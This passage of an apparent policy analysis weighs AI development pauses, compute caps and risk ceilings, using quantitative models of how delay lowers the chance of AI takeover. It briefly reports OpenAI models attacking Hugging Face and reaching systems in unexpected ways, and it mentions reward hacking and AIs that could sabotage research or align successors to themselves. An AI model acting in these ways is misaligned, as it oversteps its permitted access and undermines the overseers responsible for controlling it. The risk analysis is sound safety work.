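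It is less certain whether these evaluators can restrain a company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them. He also expects the difference in pay to undermine the evaluators' independence, because someone who works beside Anthropic's engineers and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply for a job there. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. The lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic chose the arrangement and no law requires it to continue. Amodei now wants legislation to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

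The White House also began with voluntary promises. On September 29, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), but did not agree on dates with the companies until December 3. Each company is to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

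The summer's events seem to have shaped these promises. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to controls that stop models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways", which fits what happened at Hugging Face. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed by the accord, summarizing its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

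The table compares these steps. The dates for auditors and for Europe's high-risk rules are deadlines that had not passed by early December 2026.

| Step | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Proposal, September 12, 2026 | Announcement of access, October 15, 2026 | 1 month |
| External auditors at six companies | Accord, September 29, 2026 | Deadline, December 31, 2026 | 3 months |
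| US executive order | Open letter, March 2023 | Signing, October 30, 2023 | 7 months |
| Agency tasks under that order | Signing, October 30, 2023 | Completion, July 2024 | 9 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, 2021 | Publication, July 2024 | About 3 years |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Publication, July 2024 | New deadline, December 2, 2027 | Nearly 3.5 years |

The fastest steps are also the easiest to reverse, because they depend on a company's consent or a president's signature. Even the three months for hiring auditors is short only when counted from September 2026. Google and Meta had already signed the 2023 commitments, so their deadline falls 41 months after companies first promised outside oversight.

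### What would change if the models stood still

AI kept improving throughout these cases. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, models can handle tasks nearly five times as long by the end of a 16-month extension like Europe's, and a test designed at the start may be too easy. In a real pause, the models would stay the same while regulators worked, so the European record may understate what governments could achieve. But it could also overstate what they would achieve, because European officials kept seeing new models that reminded them why the rules mattered.

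Anthropic's latest delay comes closer to a halt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. But only one company stopped, and it was not waiting for government action.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the legal version of this rule. In that time, evaluators who already work inside a company could examine a model, but a government starting from nothing could not train evaluators or pass a law.

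A year would be enough for an executive order like Biden's, but probably not for a major law unless lawmakers had drafted it beforehand. The delay would also shrink once development resumed. In Gan's scenario, catch-up reduces a 12-month delay to 5.2 months by the time the most capable models arrive, so governments would gain less than half a year to prepare rules for those models.

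## How can months of delay be turned into a change in catastrophe probability?

Nobody has measured how much each month of a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe. Some people estimate it with a model of how safety research lowers hazard. Others use a rule of thumb for problems of unknown difficulty, or ask experts for their judgment. Their estimates of the reduction from a year's delay range from about one percentage point to 35.

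### The value of a month

Gan measures safety knowledge, S, by the protection it gives. He sets an AI model's hazard equal to the hazard it would have without any safety research, multiplied by e^(−S). Each 0.693 added to S halves the hazard of every model from then on. Safety productivity is therefore the rate at which S grows.

Take a pause of one month, after which developers follow the path they would have followed anyway, only a month later. Existing models stay in use during that month, which adds their state hazard, w. Research during the month adds an amount m to S, which lowers all later hazard by a fraction of about m. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, this saves mA. The net saving in cumulative hazard is

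v = mA − w.

The month of delay lowers total risk if v is positive. It lowers risk most while the existing models are fairly safe and most of the danger is still to come.

At the start of Gan's takeoff period, the hazard ahead is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting costs 0.00235 a month. Gan sets m at 0.0861, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The value of the first month is then

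v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117,

and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 72 percent.

Over a 12-month pause, safety knowledge grows by 12 × 0.0861 = 1.033. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.033), or 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018 of hazard, rather than the 0.028 it would add without research, because research gradually makes existing models safer during the year. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. On these numbers, a year's pause lowers the risk by 35 percentage points.

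### Where the 40 percent comes from

Gan did not work out the 40 percent from evidence about safety research. He took it from the AI Futures Project and then chose the value of m that would produce it, by solving

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12m))/m + 1.386 × e^(−12m) = 0.511.

The calculation above is this equation run forwards, so it has to return the group's guess of 40 percent. If the group had guessed 60 percent, the same method would have given a safety productivity of 3.6 percent a month, and a guess of 20 percent would have given 14.5 percent.

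The group was guessing the effect of its proposed cap on each company's risk, not of a pause. Such a cap would slow development, but it would also push companies to choose safer designs, pay for monitoring and withdraw a model caught misbehaving. These measures might account for much of the improvement. Gan calls his translation of the guess into a 12-month pause a modeling assumption.

It is even unclear how much delay the group had in mind. The group says its figures imply an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the companies would together accumulate a hazard of 0.511 in about 17 months, close to the 18 months of the full-speed path. But in Gan's version, the pause and the takeoff period last 30 months in total.

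Gan's formula is still useful for applying one guess consistently to other cases. For example, it can show how much the result depends on what companies do with their compute during a pause. He assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because companies learn from studying the models they already sell. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. The table applies these assumptions to a 12-month pause at the start, after which developers resume their old path.

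| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 times the usual | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent | The usual | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the 50 percent freed from capability research | 2.16 times the usual | 15% |

These results also assume that everything researchers learn from early models protects later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless over the takeoff period, Gan finds that the last kind of pause lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60.

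He also tried ten versions of how safety research might work, varying its productivity, how well knowledge carries over, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. In each version, developers catch up after the pause, and the pause starts at the best time for that version. A one-year pause lowers the risk by 21 to 68 points if the freed compute moves to safety, and by 6 to 17 points if all the compute serves customers instead. A pause helps in every version, but the ranges are too wide to say much about the size of the gain without knowing how productive safety research is.

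### Starting from a lower risk

Many people who worry about AI put the risk well below 75 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk as much as 20, and Amodei 25. These figures don't all measure the same thing, since losing control of AI doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

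Gan's formula can start from any of them. It removes the same proportion of cumulative hazard each time, 63 percent for a 12-month pause, provided the hazard of waiting is lower in the same proportion. The gain in percentage points is very different:

| Risk at full speed | After a 6-month pause | After 12 months | After 24 months | Points gained in the first month | Points gained in the twelfth month |
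|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57% | 40% | 18% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 16% | 10% | 4.0% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A year's pause removes 35 percentage points from a 75 percent risk, about 15 from a 25 percent risk and 6 from a 10 percent risk. Later months also reduce the risk by less than earlier ones, because each removes 8.3 percent of a smaller remainder. Starting from 25 percent, the first year removes 15 points and the second removes 6.

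The reduction in percentage points shrinks again when the starting risk is very high. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 98 percent would still put it at 76 percent after a year's pause, a reduction of 22 points. The initial hazard is so high that even a large cut leaves enough to make catastrophe probable.

A person's estimate of the starting risk should also be consistent with their estimate of how productive safety research is. The 75 percent risk in Gan's scenario already accounts for the protection from safety research during 18 months at full speed. If research is only half as productive as he assumes and unprotected models are just as dangerous, the risk at full speed is 93.5 percent. If it is a quarter as productive, the risk is almost 98 percent. Someone who lowers their estimate of safety productivity should therefore usually raise their estimate of the starting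 risk, unless they also come to think that unprotected models are less dangerous.

### Research on a problem of unknown difficulty

In Gan's formula, safety improves a little every month. But safety might instead depend on a single breakthrough, as people who think alignment needs a new theory tend to believe. A pause would then help only if it let researchers make that breakthrough before dangerous AI arrived.

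Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the amount of resources needed to solve it, and that spending less achieves nothing. The model is for problems whose difficulty nobody can guess to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, proving a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and writing down an exact description of human values.

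With so little to go on, Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. The difficulty is then as likely to lie between 10 and 100 units of research as between 100 and 1,000. If the plausible range covers k orders of magnitude, raising total research from R to R + ΔR increases the chance of success by

log₁₀(1 + ΔR/R)/k.

These are called logarithmic returns. Every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success, but each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

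For a pause, R is all the safety research that people would have finished before dangerous AI arrived if development had continued at full speed, and ΔR is the research the pause adds. If R equals ten years of work at a steady rate, a one-year pause at that rate adds 10 percent to R. The table compares this with a pause that doubles R.

| Plausible range of difficulty | Steady research for a year (total grows by 10 percent) | Pause that doubles total research |
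|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 1.4 points | 10 points |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 1.0 point | 7.5 points |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 0.7 points | 5 points |

If research continued at a steady pace, doubling the total would take a ten-year pause. To double it in one year, researchers would have to do ten years' work in that year, which a large inflow of people or AI labor might make possible. A field whose effort doubles every year would also double its total in about a year, because each year's work roughly equals all the work before it.

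These figures are changes in the chance of solving the problem. Converting them to changes in risk requires an assumption about how likely catastrophe is if nobody solves it. If catastrophe is certain in that case, then with a range of four orders of magnitude, a year of steady research lowers a 75 percent risk to 74 percent, and a doubling lowers it to about 67 percent. If an unsolved problem leads to catastrophe only one time in three, the reductions are a third as large.

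How much extra safety research reduces a low starting risk therefore depends on why the risk is low. Someone might put the risk at 25 percent because they think safety is probably easy and researchers will probably solve it in time. Doubling the research could then still remove 7.5 percentage points. Someone else might also say 25 percent, but because they think researchers have only a one in four chance of solving safety and failure would usually be harmless. In that case, the same doubling removes only 2.5 points.

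Failure so far also changes the estimate. If researchers have already worked through the easiest of four orders of magnitude without success, only three remain, and doubling the effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 7.5. This assumes that researchers would recognize a solution if they had one, which is doubtful for AI safety because a method that works on today's models could fail on stronger ones.

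Cotton-Barratt argues in a follow-up that errors in the assumed difficulty matter less than one might expect, because the formula uses only its logarithm. He compares someone who sees an even chance of success by the time total research has grown a thousandfold with someone who sees a two-thirds chance by the time it has grown a hundredfold. Although these views are very different, doubling total research adds 5 percentage points for the first person and 10 for the second.

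Some errors matter much more. If the problem may be impossible, the gain has to be multiplied by the chance that a solution exists. The model also fails when people know that part of the work is long and unavoidable, because they can't succeed until they finish it. Nor was the model meant for engineering work that repeats a known task, as Anthropic's check of its training tasks in the spring of 2026 largely did. Staff could count the backlog and work through it, so a pause to clear it had a fairly predictable result, which the model would understate.

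Progress on parts of a problem may also be misleading. Cotton-Barratt warns that nearly all the difficulty may lie in one part, in which case solving the others brings the full solution hardly any closer. A good year of research on reward hacking would then provide little evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

### What experts expect from more time

Experts can weigh considerations that neither formula includes, but few have said how the risk would change with the time available. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did so in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if the leading company makes little effort to slow down and only a small group inside it works seriously on the problem. His estimate falls to about 20 percent if the company is willing to use a lead of two to nine months for safety work,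 13 percent if the US government helps secure one to three years, and 7 percent under a strong international agreement that allows about ten years.

The fall from 45 to 20 percent cuts cumulative hazard by 63 percent, as much as a full year's pause does in Gan's scenario. Extra time after that reduces the risk much less. Going from several months to a year or more removes 7 percentage points, and going from there to a decade removes another 6. Each of these steps multiplies the available time roughly four- or fivefold, so Greenblatt's judgments look more like logarithmic returns than a constant 8.3 percent a month.

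But his situations differ in more than time. A company that uses its lead for safety is probably more careful in other ways, and a government that secures three years probably also demands better security. Much of the fall from 45 to 20 percent may come from the company's attitude rather than the extra time. Forcing an unwilling company to stop for six months might therefore reduce the risk far less.

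Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is less optimistic than Greenblatt about a long delay. In his group's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that he still puts the chance of catastrophe under this plan at roughly 15 percent. That is about twice Greenblatt's figure for a similar amount of time.

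The 15 percent figure is also far above what Gan's formula would give. If research removed 8.3 percent of later hazard a month for ten years, a 75 percent risk would fall to under 3 percent, and nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the wait itself. For the risk to end at 15 percent, research would have to remove hazard more slowly, at about 2.4 percent a month. The comparison is rough because Plan A slows development without stopping it, but it suggests that a research productivity fitted to one year should not be extended to ten.

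The table compares the methods. The rows on unknown difficulty assume that the difficulty ranges over four orders of magnitude and that catastrophe is certain if nobody solves the problem.

| Method | Risk without the extra time | With about a year | With about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's formula | 75% | 40% | 3% |
| Unknown difficulty, steady research | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Unknown difficulty, total research doubles in a year | 75% | 67% | – |
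| Greenblatt's judgment | 45% | 13% (one to three years) | 7% |

### Why some people expect almost nothing

Skeptics have different reasons for expecting little from years of delay. One commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI 2040: Plan A* thinks the chance of extinction or loss of control is 98 percent if laboratories keep advancing in roughly their present way, and that regulating the research while letting it continue would hardly change that. The commenter would welcome a longer delay, but fears that someone will publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The concern is mainly that a limit on large data centers might not delay superhuman AI for long.

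Another commenter on the same page doubts that research would get far enough. As far as this person knows, people could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. In Cotton-Barratt's model, that would put most of the plausible range for the work required far above what researchers could do in ten years. Both commenters expect little from Plan A, but better enforcement would address only the first one's objection.

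Others start from a low risk and expect AI to do a great deal of good. Some of them would seriously consider a five-year delay if it lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, but they find such a large reduction implausible. Under Gan's formula, cutting a 25 percent risk to 15 percent in five years would require research to remove about 1.2 percent of later hazard a month, a seventh of the rate he assumes. For someone who starts at 10 percent, a 10-point reduction would mean eliminating the risk entirely. Two people who agree about how productive safety research is could therefore still disagree about whether the delay is worth it, because they start from different estimates of the risk.

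### How to state an estimate

An estimate needs a starting risk, a definition of the catastrophe and a time period. The AI Futures Project points out that the definition can vary widely, since a takeover could count as irreversible as soon as a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, or only after more than a billion people have died. The group also notes that METR's published risk report gives no probabilities, so there is not yet an official starting figure.

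The estimate should then use the delay that remains after developers make up some of the lost time. For example, a 12-month pause gives researchers an extra year, but they lose 6.8 months afterwards because development goes faster, which leaves 5.2 months at the end of Gan's takeoff period. If researchers learn at the same rate throughout, their extra safety knowledge at any capability level is that rate multiplied by the delay remaining at that level.

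Safety productivity should be given as a range. The table applies several values to a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's takeoff period, holding the risk under full-speed development at 75 percent. It assumes that doubling the speed of development doubles the monthly step hazard.

| Later hazard removed by a month of research | Developers resume at the old pace | Developers catch up with accumulated chips |
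|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 70% |
| 2.1% | 67% | 66% |
| 4.2% | 57% | 61% |
| 8.3% | 40% | 52% |
| 12.1% | 27% | 43% |

At Gan's productivity of 8.3 percent, catch-up leaves a risk of 52 percent, compared with 40 percent if development returns to its old pace, and so loses about a third of the gain. If research removes less than about 2.5 percent of later hazard a month, catch-up is slightly better than a return to the old pace, because the lost research time matters little and society spends fewer months exposed to the dangerous models. Under the unknown-difficulty model with steady research, catch-up would reduce the gain of a year's pause from one percentage point to about half a point.

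For example, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period might lower the chance of AI takeover from 25 percent at full speed to between 14 and 20 percent. This assumes that 5.2 months of delay remain at the end and that a month of research removes between 2.1 and 8.3 percent of later hazard. If the chance at full speed were 10 percent, the same pause would lower it to between 5 and 8 percent. Both ranges depend on a judgment about how productive safety research is. Someone who thinks it achieves nothing would expect the pause to lower the chance only from 25 to 22 percent.

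The estimate should also include the conditions under which a pause does harm. If developers return to their old pace, a month of waiting adds risk when w is larger than mA. At the start of Gan's scenario, waiting adds risk only if research removes less than 0.17 percent of later hazard a month, or if existing models are about 50 times as dangerous as he assumes. The margin is smaller if a lower share of the danger lies ahead. With a 25 percent starting risk and a quarter of the research productivity Gan assumes, waiting does harm once existing models carry a hazard above about 0.006 a month.

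If development is faster after the pause, research has to remove more of the later hazard for the pause to break even. If doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard, the minimum is 1.3 percent a month. At Gan's productivity, the pause still helps, but it leaves a risk of 59 percent, compared with 52 percent without the faster development.

A pause can also leave the most dangerous models with less protection than they would have had without it. This happens if researchers learn during the pause at less than about 56 percent of their usual rate, because they then learn less in the year than they lose from the 6.8 months cut from later development. A pause in which all compute serves customers would be just below that threshold, since Gan assumes safety learning then runs at half speed. With catch-up, such a pause leaves a risk of 70 percent, about the same as the table's figure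 for safety research that never removes any hazard. If doubled speed also quadruples the monthly step hazard, the pause raises the risk from 75 to 78 percent.

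## When should a pause start, and how long should it last?

The estimates above mostly put the pause at the start of the takeoff period, but people who favor some kind of pause disagree about whether that is the right time. Some want to stop immediately, while others would keep going until models are capable enough to do much of the safety research themselves.

### Stop now or wait for better models?

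Stopping early has two advantages. Anything researchers learn can protect every later model, and waiting is fairly safe while the existing models are weak.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that an early halt would give time to negotiate one.

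Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks it is too early to stop, asks, "Pause to do what?" In late 2026, part of the answer is that companies have faulty training tasks to repair, leaky test environments to secure, and misbehavior in current models to explain. That work could fill a year or two, but it would not justify stopping for decades.

Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* for a late pause if governments fail to agree on a global one. Companies that take alignment seriously would keep their lead over less careful rivals, then stop at the last possible moment and use that lead to do alignment research with the help of AIs that are almost superintelligent. Alexander calls this plan dangerous and thinks a long global pause would offer better chances of survival. Bostrom gives a political reason to wait. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would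 help more.

The research argument for starting a pause later is that stronger models make safety research more productive, and that knowledge gained from weak models loses some of its value as models improve.

### Gan's comparison of starting dates

Gan tested both claims on a 12-month pause. During the pause, the freed compute goes to safety research, and afterward developers follow the full-speed path a year late. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

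| Productivity of safety research by the end of the takeoff period | Share of early knowledge still useful by then | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | 50% | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Rising research productivity alone is not a reason to delay a pause. In this model, productivity rises with capability, which grows slowly for most of the first year, so research is only about 22 percent more productive by month 9.2 than at the start. If half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start moves to month 2.1, but waiting until then improves the result by only 0.03 percentage points over starting at once.

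Waiting until month 9.2 is best only when both effects operate. Researchers learn more during the later pause, and less of what they learn fades before the end. The later pause cuts the hazard of the final models by 79 percent, compared with 67 percent for the early one. It leaves the models of the first nine months without the extra protection of an early pause, but in Gan's main scenario only about 6 percent of the full-speed hazard falls in those months.

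Even in the case most favorable to waiting, starting immediately loses only 3 percentage points, while starting too late can be far worse. The next table applies Gan's formula for the value of a month to later starts, assuming constant productivity and that all knowledge carries over.

| Start of the 12-month pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 19% |
| Month 12 | 31% |
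| Month 15 | 50% |
| Month 16 | 63% |
| Month 17 | 81% |

The risk rises because developers hold a more dangerous model during the pause, and because new knowledge can't prevent harm that has already happened. By month 17, more than half of the full-speed hazard has passed. A pause that starts after month 16.7 makes catastrophe more likely than no pause at all. If developers use all their compute to serve customers during the pause, researchers learn more slowly and the cutoff is month 14.8 instead.

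Most of the danger may come from advancing to new models rather than from keeping existing ones. If state hazard, the danger from keeping existing models, made up only a tenth of the full-speed hazard, a pause in month 17 would leave a risk of 62 percent instead of 81 percent. That would be better than not pausing, but much worse than pausing at the start.

A late pause also requires good timing, because capability rises quickly near the end. A government that means to stop in month 12 but acts in month 15 faces a 50 percent risk instead of 31 percent. It would have to judge how far capability had advanced from imperfect tests, while companies had their strongest reasons yet to continue.

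### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom advises moving quickly toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), then pausing briefly before putting it to full use ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He counts only the interests of people alive today, and he uses his basic models to find the launch date that would give them the longest expected lives.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it lengthens expected life when

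(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on curing aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

The next model lets people wait while safety improves. Deaths during the delay enter as a yearly death rate, m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent. After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. Safety work lowers the risk of the launch at a continuous rate r. Waiting is worthwhile until that risk has fallen to

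P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, so r is 0.105. P* is then 18.6 percent, and a launch that would carry a 50 percent risk today should wait 9.4 years. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die during that year and miss the benefits of a successful launch.

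Bostrom gives the best delay for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

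Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and progress on safety is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the safety work is soon done and a long delay is unnecessary. If it is very slow, too many people die during the delay for too little extra safety.

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the years before AGI exists from a pause afterwards. Once researchers have the system, they can test it directly and use it as an assistant. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. He also discounts future years by 3 percent a year, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and gives less weight to extra years in an already long life.

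In one scenario in Bostrom's model, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives lasts 3.6 months if launching today would carry a 5 percent risk, 9.4 months if it would carry 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it would carry 50 percent. Two of these lengths exactly match the points at which Bostrom assumes safety progress slows. The model supports pausing while safety research is unusually productive, but the length of the pause depends largely on his assumed schedule.

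If people could also choose when AGI arrives, those facing a 20 or 50 percent risk in this scenario would do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than if AGI arrived on schedule with no pause. This is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor", and it depends on safety research going much faster once AGI exists.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best plan is then to launch sooner after repeated passes and keep working after failures, instead of setting a launch date in advance. In the five-year scenario, with the true risk unknown at first, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent.

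### Objections to Bostrom's timing

Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about how dangerous it is to hold a powerful model without releasing it. In Bostrom's models, the AI catastrophe happens at launch, so keeping a finished system in the laboratory adds no risk of takeover. He also considers a world that becomes more dangerous around the arrival of AGI, but the death rate there only doubles, to 5 percent a year, or about 0.004 a month. Near the end of Gan's scenario, the rate from the model itself is 0.6 a month. A model can do harm without being on sale, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. The case for a late pause therefore depends on how well a company can contain the system it is studying.

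The assumed death rate is also too high for the near future. Bostrom derives 2.5 percent a year from an average of 40 remaining years, as though people died at the same rate at every age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. At that death rate, and with 10 percent yearly safety progress, waiting is worthwhile under the formula until the risk falls to about 6 percent, rather than 18.6 percent. The difference would shrink over a long delay, because people now alive would grow older and die at a higher rate.

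Leaving out future generations favors an early launch too. Someone who also counts everyone who might live later would accept a much longer delay for a small cut in extinction risk. Bostrom made that argument himself in 2003, and he says his timing paper does not settle which date is best overall.

The 97 percent cut-off also has an implication that few people would accept. Bostrom allows the probability to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would then pass the test, because three survivors with 1,400 years each have more years in total than 100 people with 40 each. In his more cautious models, where extra years count for less in an already long life, the best delay is somewhat longer. He does not recommend a policy based on any of them.

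### A full halt or a slower pace?

A full halt adds all its delay at one level of capability, whereas pacing spreads the delay over many. One way to pace development is to require that minimum shares of compute go to serving customers and to safety work. This would slow capability research throughout, but most of the delay would come at fairly low capability levels. The AI Futures Project, which proposed these minimums, considers this a weakness because it would rather gain time later, when moving too fast is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance.

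A rule that allows only older models to do AI research causes more of its delay late in AI development. The group likes it partly because it postpones when an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. The public would also probably get new models before companies used them to build better ones. The rule has little effect unless AI research is speeding up quickly, so skeptics of a fast takeoff have less reason to oppose it.

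A monthly risk ceiling takes effect only when risk reaches the limit. Gan's version allows a hazard of 0.049 a month across three companies, or about 1.6 percent for each. Full-speed development would exceed that limit in month 13.1. From then on, developers would have to slow down and shift compute to safety work.

Gan also ran these rules through the ten versions of safety research from the previous section, adjusting each rule to each version:

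| Rule | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 12-month pause with freed compute used for safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Only older models for AI research | Between 36 points lower and 12 points higher |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Between 74 points lower and 24 points higher |

The rules that move compute to safety early reduce risk in every version. The rules that delay development at a late stage do well if stronger models or more compute make safety research more productive, or if the danger continues after the takeoff period. Otherwise, they may prolong people's exposure to dangerous models without enough learning to make up for it.

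A ceiling also makes the length of the delay hard to predict. Gan's ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Compute shares and pauses of fixed length cause the same delay in every case, but the remaining risk varies. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both this ceiling and a 12-month limit on delay.

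One policy that can keep both promises at 69 percent of that productivity starts with a full halt for a year, while all compute goes to safety research. Developers then repeat the full-speed path with a small share of their larger stock of chips and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, but customers receive nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money.

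The most concrete recent proposal is to cap the computing power that companies use for AI capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Companies would log everything their chips do, sort the work into capability research and other uses, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Work that advances both safety and capabilities would count as capability research, so a company could not avoid the cap by calling it safety research.

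Gan's square-root rule gives a similar figure and may explain why the delay would not keep growing. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities. Capping that share at 15 percent makes research about 2.1 times slower. But if compute quadruples every year, the company regains its old research speed after about 12.6 months, and the cap never delays any milestone by more than that. The match is rough because the 64 percent is only an example. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the cap.

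Larsen and Dean think a one-year pause would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up a longer-lasting system of control.

### How long is long enough?

Gan's formula does not determine when a pause should end. If the first month lowers total risk, every later month does too, because research keeps making the waiting model safer at the same rate as its successors. Under the formula, the best choice is therefore either no pause or the longest one that rivals allow. Real research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate, since people solve the easier problems first.

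Bostrom's schedule shows how quickly the gains from a pause could shrink. If a launch carries a 50 percent risk when the pause begins, the first 1.3 years lower it to 26 percent. The next five years lower it only to 20 percent, or a little over one percentage point a year.

Whether those five years are worth it depends on what else people count. At the current death rate, about 0.75 percent of the people now alive die each year, so a year's delay leads to at most that many deaths if superintelligence would have saved them all. Counting only deaths, another year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The slow five-year stretch just exceeds that threshold, as does a year of steady research on a problem of unknown difficulty, which lowered the risk by about one point in the previous section. In Bostrom's own model, the pause ends sooner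 because the model uses the higher death rate and discounts later benefits.

These calculations assume that people can end the pause when they choose. In the 2023 debate on the EA Forum, the researcher Matthew Barnett warned that pushing for a pause with no fixed end could produce an indefinite one. Bostrom describes one way this could happen without anyone changing their mind. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few more decades suits them, and by then a new group with the same reason to wait has replaced them. wolajacy expects investors to leave during a pause and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

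In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are "probably not going to forget about it". She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

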